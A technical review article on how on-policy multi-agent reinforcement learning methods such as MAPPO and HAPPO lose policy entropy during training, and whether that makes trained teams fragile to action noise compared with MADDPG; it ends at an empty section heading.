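# Entropy Collapse and Fragility to Action Noise in On-Policy Multi-Agent Learning

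## Policies, entropy and action noise in cooperative multi-agent learning

Cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which several agents learn by trial and error to earn one shared reward. The agents may be drones in a swarm, the two hands of a robot or the inverters on a power grid. Early in training they act almost at random, which lets them discover good behaviour. Under some widely used training methods, they end up choosing nearly the same action whenever they face the same situation. Entropy is the usual measure of how random their choices are. Entropy collapse is a fall in entropy to near its minimum, especially before the team has found its best behaviour.

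Machines in the field do not always do what their controllers command, because motors stick, wind pushes drones sideways, and intruders sometimes take over devices. In *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Mao and colleagues (2025) found that teams trained with MAPPO and HAPPO coped worse with disturbed actions than teams trained with MADDPG. They attributed the difference to randomness. MAPPO and HAPPO are on-policy methods, which learn only from data that the current policy has just produced, whereas MADDPG is off-policy and also learns from stored data that older or noisier policies produced.

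### A team with one reward

The standard model of such a team is the decentralized partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP, which Amato (2024) describes in *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution*. At each step the world is in some state s, which no agent sees directly. Agent i receives an observation oᵢ, adds it to its history hᵢ of observations and actions, and picks an action aᵢ. All the agents act at once, and their joint action a moves the world to a new state s′ with probability T(s, a, s′) and gives the whole team a single reward R(s, a). The team tries to maximize its expected return, which is the expected sum of all rewards, with a reward t steps ahead multiplied by γᵗ (γ is a discount factor, often 0.99).

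In one of the tasks that Li and colleagues used, each agent controls an inverter on a solar installation and tries to keep the voltage of a distribution network within safe limits. This is difficult because the agent observes only its own zone, while the voltage there depends on the power at every other point of the network.

An agent's policy πᵢ(aᵢ|hᵢ) gives the probability of each action after each history. A deterministic policy puts all the probability on one action. Many systems use only the latest observation instead of the history, so the notation from here on is π(a|o). Each agent samples its action independently at execution, so the joint policy is the product of the individual policies, and teammates have no warning when one agent takes an unlikely action.

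Amato notes that every Dec-POMDP has an optimal joint policy that is deterministic. A team therefore does not need randomness after it has trained on an undisturbed task, although randomness helps it learn.

Training usually takes place in a simulator, where the algorithm can access the full state and every agent's action. Centralized training with decentralized execution lets the algorithm use this information while it learns, provided that each trained agent can act on its own observations alone. Most of the extra information goes into a critic, a neural network that estimates the team's expected return. The critic guides updates to the actor, the network that represents the policy. Only the actors run during execution.

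### Entropy

For a choice among discrete actions, the entropy of a policy in a given situation is

H(π(·|o)) = −Σₐ π(a|o) ln π(a|o).

It is zero when one action has probability 1, and it reaches its maximum, ln k, when all k actions are equally likely. With five actions:

| Probability of the favoured action | Probability of each other action | Entropy (nats) | Share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
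| 20% (uniform) | 20% | 1.609 | 100% |
| 90% | 2.5% | 0.464 | 29% |
| 99.9% | 0.025% | 0.009 | 0.6% |

An agent that takes its most likely action 90% of the time still has more than a quarter of the maximum entropy. Researchers normally plot entropy during training as an average over the situations the team visited, so the average can be low even if an agent's entropy is still high in a few of them.

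Continuous actions, such as the torque on a joint, need a different formula. Here the actor typically outputs the mean and the standard deviation σ of a Gaussian bell curve, and the agent draws its action from that curve. The entropy becomes

H = ½ ln(2πeσ²) ≈ 1.42 + ln σ,

where π is the number 3.14159… and not the policy. A standard deviation of 1 gives 1.42, one of 0.24 gives roughly zero, and one of 0.1 gives −0.88. Negative values arise because the curve shows probability density, which can exceed 1: with σ = 0.1 the curve peaks at about 4. There is no floor either. As σ shrinks towards zero, the entropy heads to minus infinity.

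Zero entropy therefore means complete certainty in the discrete case but a visible spread of actions in the Gaussian one. Gaussian entropy also depends on the units. Measuring the same torque in units a hundred times smaller raises the entropy by ln 100, about 4.6, although the robot moves exactly as before. An entropy of 0.46 in a traffic-light task is therefore not comparable to an entropy of 0.46 in a robot-hand task. This matters here because 15 of the 18 tasks that Li and colleagues tested have continuous actions. Comparing entropies is safe within one task and one action scale. Across continuous tasks, σ as a fraction of the allowed range is a better guide.

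### MAPPO, HAPPO and MADDPG

MAPPO is a multi-agent version of proximal policy optimization (PPO), a method that improves a policy in deliberately small steps. Yu, Velu and colleagues (2021), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games*, showed that it could match or beat the off-policy methods then in favour. The details are in the *Supplementary Materials of The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games*, by Yu, Velu and colleagues. The actor outputs a probability for each discrete action, or a Gaussian mean and standard deviation, and the agent samples from that distribution. All the randomness comes from the policy itself. After collecting a batch of experience, the algorithm computes an advantage A for each action, meaning how much better things went than the critic had expected. It then adjusts the actor to maximize the average of

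min(rA, clip(r, 1−κ, 1+κ)A) + βH(π(·|o)).

Here r is the action's new probability divided by its old one, and the clipping removes the incentive to push r far from 1. The last term is the entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for choosing actions more randomly in the situations it visits, weighted by a coefficient β that the researcher sets. MAPPO passes over each batch several times, so in the later passes the data come from a slightly outdated policy. But Yu and colleagues point out that PPO does not keep a replay buffer, which would store experience from the whole of training.

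HAPPO has the same kind of actor and the same source of randomness, and it also needs fresh data. Kuba, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Trust Region Policy Optimisation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, changed the order of updating. In their example, two agents draw numbers from Gaussians with means −0.25 and 0.25, and the reward is the product of the two numbers. If only one agent moves, it does best to shift its mean towards the other's sign. If both move by 1 at the same time, the means become 0.75 and −0.75, and the expected reward drops from −0.06 to −0.56. If the second agent instead takes account of the first one's move, it raises its mean to 1.25, and the expected reward rises to 0.94. HAPPO therefore updates the agents one after another in random order, and multiplies the advantage by the ratio of new to old probabilities for the agents already updated. However, Le and Ta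 (2026), in *Low Variance Trust Region Optimization with Independent Actors and Sequential Updates*, proved that the variance of the corrected advantage can grow exponentially with the number of agents, and saw it reach a million on a simulated humanoid with 17 agents.

MADDPG, which Lowe, Wu and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments*, uses an actor that outputs a single action μ(o) instead of a distribution. To explore during training, the algorithm adds random noise to this action before the agent executes it. The noisy behaviour policy that collects the data therefore differs from the deterministic target policy that the algorithm evaluates and improves, whereas in MAPPO the two coincide. A replay buffer stores the team's experience, up to a million steps in the original experiments. Each agent has a critic that learns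 from random samples of this buffer to estimate the return of any joint action, and the actor then shifts its output towards actions for which the critic estimates a higher return. This step requires actions that can vary smoothly, so Lowe and colleagues handled discrete messages with the Gumbel-Softmax estimator, a smooth approximation of a random discrete choice.

### Action noise and robustness

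Action noise is a disturbance at execution that makes an agent's action differ from the one its policy chose. The form used here goes back to single-agent work by Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*. With probability 1−ε the agent's own policy π acts, and with probability ε another policy π̂ acts in its place. The executed behaviour is the mixture

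(1−ε)π + επ̂.

Tessler and colleagues compare this mixture to a sudden push, and a second kind of disturbance to a constant force. The second kind blends the two actions, so that every action is slightly off. The difference matters to whether determinism causes fragility. They proved that some deterministic policy is always optimal under the mixture, even against the worst possible π̂, but under the blend the best policy may have to be random. Their proof covers one agent facing an adversary, not a team whose members observe different things.

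Li and colleagues applied the mixture to teams, with three choices of π̂. A random π̂ represents an actuator error or a lost connection. A greedy worst-case π̂ takes the action with the lowest estimated value at each step if the critic can evaluate actions, and otherwise the action that is least likely under the agent's own policy. MADDPG's critic estimates the value of actions, whereas the critics of MAPPO and HAPPO estimate only the value of states, so the greedy disturbance presumably uses the first rule for MADDPG and the second for MAPPO and HAPPO. A learned π̂ is trained by reinforcement learning to minimize the team's return over the whole episode.

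Li and colleagues set ε to 0.1 when noise affected every agent and to 0.2 when it affected only one. Even at the lower setting, some agent is disturbed in many steps. If the disturbances are independent, the chance that at least one of N agents is disturbed in a given step is 1 − 0.9ᴺ, which is 47% for six agents and 98% for the 38 agents of the largest voltage task. In that task, nearly four agents are disturbed in an average step. Noise on a single agent tests whether the others can compensate for one unreliable member. The paper's appendix describes the learned single-agent disturbance as acting with probability 1, not 0.2, which would mean complete control of that agent's actions and a much harsher test.

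Robustness, as Li and colleagues define it, is the expected return of a fixed, trained policy while the disturbance is going on:

J_robust(π) = E over disturbances u of E[Σₜ γᵗrₜ | π, u].

The cooperative return is the same quantity with no disturbance. Tessler and colleagues instead score a policy by its return against the worst π̂, though the two approaches are similar when π̂ is trained to lower the team's return. Li and colleagues distinguish robustness from resilience, which is the return a team earns after the disturbance has stopped and left it in a bad state.

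Under this definition, robustness is the level of performance under noise, not the size of the drop. A team that falls from 100 to 70 is more robust than one that falls from 60 to 55. A method can therefore look robust simply because it learned the task better, and a method with a small percentage loss may have performed poorly even without noise.

### The claim and its four links

The explanation that Li and colleagues give for MADDPG's advantage takes up only a few sentences. On-policy teams, they write, begin with high randomness, but their policies become more deterministic as they converge, "making it still non-robust against action noise". MADDPG goes on injecting noise into its actions throughout training, and they hold that this contributes to its robustness, "especially in late-stage policies that retain some level of stochastic behavior". Taken apart, the argument has four links:

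1. Entropy falls: MAPPO and HAPPO training drives policies close to deterministic.
2. Low entropy leaves the team fragile: a team with such policies earns less under action noise because its members have lost their randomness.
3. Off-policy noise persists: MADDPG's exploration noise continues to the end of training.
4. Persistence protects: that continuing noise is what makes the finished team robust.

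Researchers can check training logs and settings to see whether entropy falls and whether the noise persists. Both depend partly on the entropy coefficient and the scale of the exploration noise, which the researcher chooses. The two causal links are much harder to establish. MADDPG differs from MAPPO in its actor, critic and data as well as its noise, and any of these differences could produce a gap in robustness.

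There is also a tension in the argument. If a lack of randomness at execution were enough to make a team fragile, MADDPG teams should be the most fragile, because a MADDPG actor without its exploration noise is fully deterministic, while a MAPPO policy that samples its actions is not. The explanation could still hold if either the exploration noise was on when Li and colleagues tested the teams, or the protection comes from what the actors and critics learned while the noise was on. In the second case, the entropy of the finished policy is the wrong thing to measure.

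## How on-policy training makes policies nearly deterministic

MAPPO and HAPPO both refine the policy gradient, a rule that raises the probability of actions that did better than expected and lowers the probability of the rest. Repeated often enough, this rule alone makes the policy nearly deterministic. How close the policy gets to fully deterministic depends on the entropy bonus, the scale of the rewards and some details of PPO.

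### The policy-gradient update

For discrete actions, the actor outputs a number θₐ (a logit) for each action a, and the softmax function turns these numbers into probabilities:

π(a) = exp(θₐ) / Σ_b exp(θ_b).

Take a single situation. Let Q(a) be the expected return after action a, and let V be the average of Q under the current policy. The derivative of V with respect to θₐ is π(a)(Q(a) − V), so a gradient step of size η changes each logit by

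Δθₐ = ηπ(a)A(a), where A(a) = Q(a) − V.

An action gains if it beats the current average, and its logit moves in proportion to how often the policy already takes it.

Suppose there are two actions, L with a return of 1 and R with a return of 0. Training starts from equal logits with η = 2:

| Updates | Probability of L | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 0.693 |
| 1 | 73.1% | 0.582 |
| 2 | 85.6% | 0.411 |
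| 3 | 90.7% | 0.309 |
| 4 | 93.2% | 0.249 |
| 5 | 94.6% | 0.209 |

After 100 updates, R has a probability of about 0.25% and the entropy is below 0.02. If p is the probability of L, each update widens the gap between the logits by 4p(1−p), which shrinks as p approaches 1, so entropy approaches zero without reaching it. Training has worked correctly, since L is the better action and the expected return has risen from 0.5 to more than 0.99.

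MAPPO does not have access to Q, so it estimates advantages from the actions it samples. If the policy takes an action 1% of the time in a given situation, a thousand visits to that situation yield about ten samples of the action. If the probability is 0.01%, about nine in ten batches of a thousand visits contain no samples of the action, and the algorithm learns nothing new about its value from those batches.

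### Entropy change as a covariance

The same algebra gives the change in entropy. The derivative of H with respect to θₐ is −π(a)(ln π(a) + H). Multiplying by the logit changes and summing over actions gives, for small steps,

ΔH ≈ −η Cov(ln π(a), π(a)A(a)),

where the covariance runs over actions drawn from the policy. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, used this relation to explain why language models lose entropy during reinforcement learning. In the two-action example it predicts a fall of 0.155 at the second update, against an actual fall of 0.171. At the first update it predicts no change, because both actions are equally likely and ln π does not vary. The real fall of 0.111 comes from the size of the step, which the approximation ignores.

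Entropy falls when the covariance is positive, meaning that the actions the policy already favours tend to be the ones with high advantages. verl's *Recipe* (2025), a documentation page for a training library, notes that a rare action with a high advantage raises entropy instead, because probability moves to it from the favoured action. This happens mostly when the policy favours the wrong actions. Once learning has moved probability towards the better actions, the covariance tends to be positive, and Cui and colleagues found that it stayed mostly positive throughout training.

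They also reported that the covariance matched the measured entropy changes exactly. But Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, measured both quantities in five training set-ups and found generally small rank correlations between them. They suggest that the optimizer explains the discrepancy. The derivation assumes plain gradient steps, whereas language-model training normally uses AdamW, which rescales the step for each parameter. MAPPO implementations commonly use the closely related Adam, so the formula explains why entropy falls better than it predicts how fast.

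Narrowing also reinforces itself, because it leaves fewer trials of the unlikely actions and raises the average return that every action is compared against. Suppose the example has a third action, M, with a return of 0.6, and all three actions start with equal probability. The average return is 0.53, so M's advantage is positive at first. As L takes over and the average passes 0.6, M's advantage becomes negative. In a team, the value of an agent's action also depends on what its teammates do. The more predictable they become, the more the agent gains by adapting to their habits.

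A nearly deterministic policy is slow to change back. *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR with a Gradient-Preserving Perspective* (2026) points out that, without entropy control, the policy's entropy limits the size of its gradient. If L and R swapped returns after the hundredth update, the next update would shrink the gap of about 6 between their logits by only 0.01. The policy would need roughly another hundred updates just to return to even odds.

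### Gaussian policies

With a continuous action, the agent draws a = μ + σz, where z is a standard normal random number. Expanding Q around the mean gives an expected return of approximately

Q(μ) + ½σ²Q″(μ),

where Q″ is the curvature of the return. The slope term drops out because positive and negative deviations cancel. The derivative with respect to σ is σQ″, so the policy gradient narrows the policy wherever Q is concave, as it is around a peak, and widens it where Q is convex, as in a dip between two good actions. A policy may therefore spread out early in training and contract once its mean is near a peak.

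Without an entropy bonus, the policy's standard deviation σ keeps shrinking, though ever more slowly. If training adjusts ln σ, 1/σ² grows by 2η|Q″| per update. Starting from σ = 1 with η|Q″| = 0.01, σ falls to 0.58 after 100 updates and 0.07 after 10,000.

An entropy bonus supplies a floor. The entropy of a Gaussian is a constant plus ln σ, so near a peak the part of the objective that depends on σ becomes

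−½|Q″|σ² + β ln σ,

and this is greatest at

σ² = β/|Q″|.

With β = 0.01 and |Q″| = 1, the standard deviation settles at 0.1. This equals the fixed exploration noise that MADDPG uses in the comparison by Li and colleagues, so a converged MAPPO policy is not necessarily less random than MADDPG was during training.

The floor varies greatly with the task. The same bonus leaves σ = 0.01 in a task that requires precision (|Q″| = 100) and σ = 1 in a forgiving one (|Q″| = 0.01). Multiplying all rewards by 100 also multiplies the curvature by 100 and cuts σ to a tenth of its value, although the task is unchanged. MAPPO is unlikely to have ended up equally deterministic across the 15 continuous tasks in that study.

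In a team, the expansion has one curvature term ½σᵢ²Qᵢᵢ for each agent i. The cross terms vanish because the agents draw their actions independently. Suppose two robots push a box, and the reward is −(a₁ + a₂ − 1)². Because their draws are independent, one robot cannot push less when the other happens to push too hard, and the team loses σ₁² + σ₂² on average. Each robot can reduce that loss by reducing its own action noise, whatever its partner does.

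### Normalization, clipping and repeated updates

PPO implementations usually divide the advantages in a batch by their standard deviation, which removes information about the size of the reward differences. *Long-MDR* (Tai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains research agents without this division, so two attempts with rewards of 0.80 and 0.30 get advantages of +0.50 and −0.50, while two attempts whose rewards differ by 0.02 get only +0.02 and −0.02. Dividing each pair by its own standard deviation would give both pairs the same advantages.

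For the Gaussian policy, dividing by s changes the balance point to σ² = βs/|Q″|. With β = 0.01 and |Q″| = 1, σ settles at 0.32 when s is 10 and at 0.03 when s is 0.1. However, s can shrink along with σ. If the policy's own randomness is the only source of variation in returns, s near a peak equals |Q″|σ²/√2. The normalized gradient then pushes σ down with strength √2/σ, while the bonus pushes it up with strength β/σ. Both grow at the same rate as σ shrinks, so the bonus can't stop the contraction at any β below √2, or about 1.41. The two-action example behaves the same way, with a threshold of about 1.5.

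That case is idealized. Real batches mix many situations, and teammates and the environment add variation, so s stays above zero and a floor usually returns. The height of the floor then depends on how noisy the task is, so β alone does not determine it.

Clipping has little effect on where the balance lies, since the pulls cancel there and the policy barely moves, but it does affect how the policy gets there. With the common clipping range of 0.2, an action's probability can rise from 60% to 72% before the incentive to raise it further disappears, but only from 1% to 1.2%. Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning*, separated the effect of clipping from that of learning by analysing random rewards unrelated to the actions. Without clipping, such rewards leave entropy unchanged to first order. Clipping the increases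 for actions with positive advantages lowers entropy, and clipping the decreases for actions with negative advantages raises it.

Experiments by Jin and colleagues fit this account. Raising the upper limit from 0.2 to 0.28 prevented entropy collapse in their language model, and loosening the lower limit to 0.28 produced the worst collapse. However, Park and colleagues show that the direction of clipping's effect on entropy depends on how the policy distributes probability among actions. Pretrained language models put most of their probability on a few of many thousands of possible tokens, whereas a new MAPPO actor chooses almost evenly among five or ten actions. Clipping could therefore push the actor's entropy in the opposite direction.

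The effect of repeated updates on the same batch probably carries over better, since MAPPO makes them too. When Jin and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with one, two or four updates per batch, its entropy was 0.136, 0.050 and 0.038, respectively. He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report*, also found that reusing data sped up collapse. Both groups call the extra updates "off-policy" because the data are slightly out of date, but neither is referring to a replay buffer like MADDPG's. However, extra updates seem to amplify change in whichever direction entropy is already moving. When Jin and colleagues used the looser upper limit, entropy rose, and extra updates made it rise faster.

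### What the entropy bonus leaves

For discrete actions in a single situation, the policy that maximizes Σₐπ(a)Q(a) + βH has a simple form. Setting the derivative to zero, subject to the probabilities summing to 1, gives ln π(a) = Q(a)/β + constant, or

π(a) ∝ exp(Q(a)/β).

The odds between two actions therefore depend exponentially on the difference in value divided by β. For two actions whose values differ by 0.1:

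| β | Odds for the better action | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.7 to 1 | 0.58 |
| 0.05 | 7.4 to 1 | 0.37 |
| 0.01 | 22,000 to 1 | 0.0005 |
| 0.005 | 485 million to 1 | 0.00000004 |

Researchers do use coefficients in this range. Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025), in *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, report that earlier work on Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game, used at most 0.1 and sometimes as little as 0.005 with a close relative of MAPPO. Whether such a bonus preserves any useful randomness depends on the size of the rewards. For He and colleagues, the effect of the bonus was so sensitive to the coefficient and the training data that they gave up on a fixed coefficient and adjusted it during training.

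A constant entropy bonus matters most while differences in value are small, as they often are early in training on cooperative tasks. In one simple example, a team earns a reward of 1 only if four agents all pick the right one of five actions. While three of them choose at random, the fourth gains only 1/125, or 0.008, by choosing correctly. With β = 0.01, the bonus limits its odds of choosing the right action over any given wrong one to 2.2 to 1. Once the other three have learned to choose correctly, the gain is 1, and with the same β the odds rise to e¹⁰⁰ to 1. The bonus therefore keeps the agents trying alternatives while they have little evidence, but the final policy is still practically deterministic.

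### The bonus and the maximum-entropy objective

Some methods go further and treat entropy as part of the reward. Under the maximum-entropy objective, the team maximizes the expected sum of R + βH over all steps, so actions are also rewarded for the entropy they lead to later. PPO's entropy bonus does not train agents to reach states where they can act randomly with little loss of reward.

Forkel and colleagues write down the difference exactly. The gradient of the maximum-entropy objective equals the policy gradient with an entropy bonus plus the extra term

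β E[Σₜ ∇ln π(aₜ|hₜ) Σ_{t′>t} γ^{t′} H(π(·|h_{t′}))].

Here π is the joint policy and hₜ is the history up to step t. The inner sum is the discounted future entropy, and it multiplies ∇ln π(aₜ|hₜ) as future reward does in the ordinary policy gradient. The extra term makes an action more likely if high-entropy situations tend to follow it. PPO's bonus omits this term, and Forkel and colleagues note that what remains is generally not the gradient of any objective.

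An agent chooses between two rooms. In the first, all five actions earn 1, and in the second, one action earns 1 and the other four earn nothing. With an entropy bonus weighted by β = 0.1, the agent learns to act at random in the first room and almost deterministically in the second. It earns practically the same reward in both, so it is indifferent between them. Under the maximum-entropy objective, the first room's value is higher by β ln 5, and the agent chooses it five times as often as the second.

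MAPPO with an entropy bonus is therefore not strictly maximum-entropy learning. It would be if it added the entropy to the reward before computing returns and advantages. This difference matters for action noise because wrong actions in the forgiving room don't reduce the reward. Maximum-entropy learning rewards agents for going there, even if training includes no disturbances, while MAPPO's entropy bonus does not.

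### A team that settles for 5

In the two-action example, losing entropy was harmless. Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Entropy Heterogeneous-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, constructed a game in which the same updates leave a team with a quarter of the reward it could have had. Two agents choose among actions A, B and C at the same time, and the payoffs are:

| | Agent 2: A | Agent 2: B | Agent 2: C |
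|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1: A** | 5 | −20 | −20 |
| **Agent 1: B** | −20 | 10 | −20 |
| **Agent 1: C** | −20 | −20 | 20 |

Each matching pair is a convention. Once both agents follow it, neither can gain by changing alone, so all three pairs are Nash equilibria. Liu and colleagues start both agents with probabilities of 60% for A and 20% each for B and C, to represent a team that has found a fairly good solution by chance early on. The average payoff at these starting probabilities is −8.2, because the agents fail to match 56% of the time.

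From one agent's point of view, with the other still playing 60/20/20, the actions are worth:

- A: 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × (−20) = −5, an advantage of +3.2
- B: 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × (−20) = −14, an advantage of −5.8
- C: 0.2 × 20 + 0.8 × (−20) = −12, an advantage of −3.8

The pair (C, C) has an advantage of 28.2, the highest in the game, but it comes up only 4% of the time, because an agent that picks C usually has a teammate who picked something else. MAPPO therefore makes both agents more likely to choose A, which lowers the advantage of C for each of them. After one softmax update with η = 0.1, the probabilities of A, B and C are 66.7%, 16.3% and 17.0%, and the advantage of C has dropped from −3.8 to −6.3. Eventually, both agents always choose A.

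HAPPO's sequential updates do not help. By the time the second agent updates, the first has already moved towards A, and the correction for that move makes A look even better. Liu and colleagues calculated these results with exact expected values, so they are not due to sampling error. The calculations left out clipping, which Liu and colleagues say does not affect the outcome. Both algorithms also settled on A when run for 200 episodes.

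The agents' starting probabilities determine which convention they learn. An agent does better with C than with A whenever its teammate is more than 0.625 times as likely to choose C as A. If both agents started with equal probabilities, C would be their best choice from the first update. With the 60/20/20 start, the team heads for the wrong convention while its entropy is still 0.95 nats, 86% of the maximum. Low entropy therefore did not cause the mistake, but it makes the mistake permanent, because two agents that never try C cannot discover that choosing it together earns a reward of 20.

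An ordinary entropy bonus would not move them from A to C. A is initially worth 7 more than C, so β would have to exceed 7/ln 3, or about 6.4, to outweigh the difference. In exact calculations by Liu and colleagues, their maximum-entropy method, HASAC, stays with A at an entropy weight of 5 and switches to C at 10. The game lasts only one step, so there is no future entropy and the extra term from Forkel and colleagues is zero. HASAC therefore switches because of the large entropy weight, and its result is not evidence that the maximum-entropy objective works better than a bonus of the same size.

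### Convergence and collapse

Low entropy at the end of training can accompany either success or failure. A team has zero entropy whether it always plays (C, C) or always plays (A, A). In *An Entropy Regularization Free Mechanism for Policy-based Reinforcement Learning*, Xiao, Fan and colleagues (2021) use the term "policy collapse" only when entropy drops to zero while the policy is still far from optimal.

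That definition is hard to apply when nobody knows the optimum, as in most realistic tasks. Tai and colleagues, who regard convergence and entropy collapse as different events, watch for a sustained fall in entropy together with a plateau in reward. A team that has finished learning would also meet both conditions, so their next step is more informative. They go back to the last checkpoint before the fall, restart with a stronger entropy bonus and a lower learning rate, and train until the reward levels off again. If the reward ends up higher, the original run had stopped improving too early. If it doesn't, the team may already have been near its best, or the stronger bonus may still have been too weak for the team to reach a better convention.

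The fragility Li and colleagues describe does not depend on this distinction, since their explanation requires only that the final policy be nearly deterministic. Premature collapse could still make a team look less robust in their measurements, because a team that has settled on a poor convention performs worse even without noise.

### Measurements from language models

The most detailed entropy curves come from reinforcement learning on large language models. Unlike MAPPO, this training involves one policy with no teammates, uses text tokens as actions, and starts from a pretrained model instead of near-random behaviour. The rewards usually come from checking answers to mathematics or programming problems. The softmax algebra is the same in both settings, but entropy may fall at a different speed, and its fall may affect performance differently.

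Cui and colleagues found a steep early drop in every run without an intervention on entropy. According to Leon Ericsson's summary of the paper (2025), which covers eleven models from four families, entropy had fallen by 73% after 200 gradient steps, about a twelfth of training. By then the models had made 76% of their eventual gains. Cui and colleagues fitted the relationship with

R = −a·exp(H) + b,

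where R is performance and a and b are constants for a given model and task. On this account a model buys performance with entropy, and it reaches a ceiling of b − a when the entropy runs out.

The trade-off between entropy and performance is not fixed. Jin and colleagues raised the entropy bonus whenever entropy fell below the model's starting level of 0.37. Accuracy on AIME 2024, a set of competition mathematics problems, kept improving and overtook that of a model whose entropy had collapsed. Cui and colleagues got a similar benefit by limiting the updates with the highest covariance. On the 32-billion-parameter model, verl lists an average score of 52.2 across seven benchmarks with the better of their two methods, compared with 45.8 without it. Faster collapse also generally went with worse test results in work by He and colleagues.

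These experiments support the idea that early loss of entropy can hold learning back, but more entropy is not always better. In the Llama runs with one, two and four updates per batch, average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks fell along with entropy, from 26.0% to 22.3% to 21.4%. Yet when Jin and colleagues trained the same model only on tokens with zero or negative advantages, entropy rose to 2.18 and accuracy was just 17.1%. In *Quantile Advantage Estimation*, Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025) describe a similar failure, which they call "entropy explosion". With a looser upper clipping limit, their model's entropy rose sharply between steps 10 and 80 and stayed high and unstable after step 100, while performance stalled.

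Some models perform well with hardly any entropy. In *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026), a method called GTPO drove entropy close to zero early in training, yet the resulting 3- and 7-billion-parameter models solved 61% and 71% of the problems in the MATH500 benchmark, respectively. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's account of many training runs, describes some low-entropy runs as productive sharpening and recommends reading entropy alongside validation scores. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) notes that one group improved performance by minimizing entropy, but treats whether the two have a direct causal link as an open question. A falling entropy curve from MAPPO would therefore show that the policy had become more deterministic, but not whether the team performed worse as a result.

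Measured entropy also depends on which inputs researchers test. Jin and colleagues found that entropy fell faster on prompts from the domain the model was training on than on prompts from other domains. Similarly, in a team of agents, the policy's entropy may stay higher in situations that were rare in training, and a disturbed action can put the team in such a situation.

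## How action noise harms a team trained without it

A disturbed action may be harmful in itself. It can also lead the team into states that were rare late in training and disrupt teammates that were relying on the intended action. Low entropy contributes to all three effects, but less than Li and colleagues' explanation suggests.

### Sharp optima

The direct cost depends on how steeply the return falls away from the chosen actions. Stack the actions of all agents into one vector a, and let a* be the joint action that a trained team chooses in some situation. Noise adds a random vector δ with mean zero and covariance matrix Σ. For small noise,

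Q(a* + δ) ≈ Q(a*) + gᵀδ − ½δᵀHδ.

Here g is the slope of Q at a*, and H is the matrix of its second derivatives with the sign reversed (a curvature, not an entropy). The slope term averages to zero because δ does. The average of δᵀHδ is the sum of HᵢⱼΣᵢⱼ over all pairs of actions, which is the trace of HΣ, so

expected loss ≈ ½ tr(HΣ).

Independent noise makes Σᵢⱼ zero for different agents, so the cross terms vanish, as they did for the agents' own randomness. With one action per agent, the loss is then half the sum of Hᵢᵢσᵢ². The cross terms describe how the effect of one agent's action depends on another's. For symmetric noise, this dependence affects the loss only through terms of size σᵢ²σⱼ², so small independent disturbances harm a tightly coupled team no more than a loosely coupled one with the same Hᵢᵢ.

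When noise is correlated across robots, the cross terms no longer average to zero. In the earlier box-pushing example with N robots, the average penalty from independent noise is Nσ². If a gust of wind shifts every robot's push by the same amount, the average penalty is N²σ², which is ten times as large for ten robots.

The disturbances in the tests by Li and colleagues are often large. Suppose actions range from −1 to 1, the agent intends action μ, and noise replaces it with a uniformly random one with probability ε. The average squared deviation is ε(μ² + ⅓). At ε = 0.1, this matches Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.18 if μ is 0, and 0.31 if μ is 0.8. Replacement also pulls the average action towards the middle of the range. When an agent chooses an action at the limit of the range, reward is usually still rising towards that limit, so this shift lowers its reward as well.

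Curvature also links low entropy to fragility, because a sharp peak in Q produces both. With an entropy bonus of weight β, a Gaussian policy settles at σ² = β/|Q″|. A policy that settles at standard deviation σ is therefore at a peak with curvature β/σ², where action noise of standard deviation s reduces the expected value by ½βs²/σ². With β = 0.01 and s = 0.2, a policy that settled at σ = 0.1 loses 0.02 per disturbed decision, and one that settled at σ = 0.01 loses 2. Across tasks, low entropy would thus predict fragility even if randomness offered no protection.

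Single-agent experiments show how much the shape of the optimum can matter. Lee and Yoon (2025), in *Flat Reward in Policy Parameter Space Implies Robust Reinforcement Learning*, trained simulated walking robots without added action noise, using ordinary PPO and a variant called SAM+PPO. The variant looks for network parameters at which small changes barely affect the return. Both versions used the same hyperparameters and five seeds. Lee and Yoon then added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 to the actions:

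| Robot | PPO, without → with noise | Loss | SAM+PPO, without → with noise | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 4,758 → 1,469 | 69% | 6,523 → 4,949 | 24% |
| Hopper | 3,217 → 1,467 | 54% | 3,766 → 2,312 | 39% |
| Walker2d | 4,883 → 607 | 88% | 5,129 → 2,033 | 60% |

The largest curvature of the return with respect to the parameters fell from 15,193 to 276 on HalfCheetah and from 7,240 to 272 on Walker2d. On Hopper it fell only from 131 to 81, and robustness also improved least there. In a separate navigation task, PPO took the shortest path between two obstacles and risked a collision, much as in the textbook cliff-walking problem, while SAM+PPO kept a safer distance.

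Lee and Yoon also offer a proof that a flat return implies robustness to disturbed actions. They reason that a small change in the parameters shifts the actions, so a return that tolerates small parameter changes must also tolerate disturbed actions. However, a parameter change shifts actions in a fixed pattern across states, while noise changes at every step. Their inequality also sets an upper limit on the disturbance a policy can tolerate, rather than a guaranteed minimum. The experiments are therefore better evidence than the proof.

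### Unfamiliar states and compounding errors

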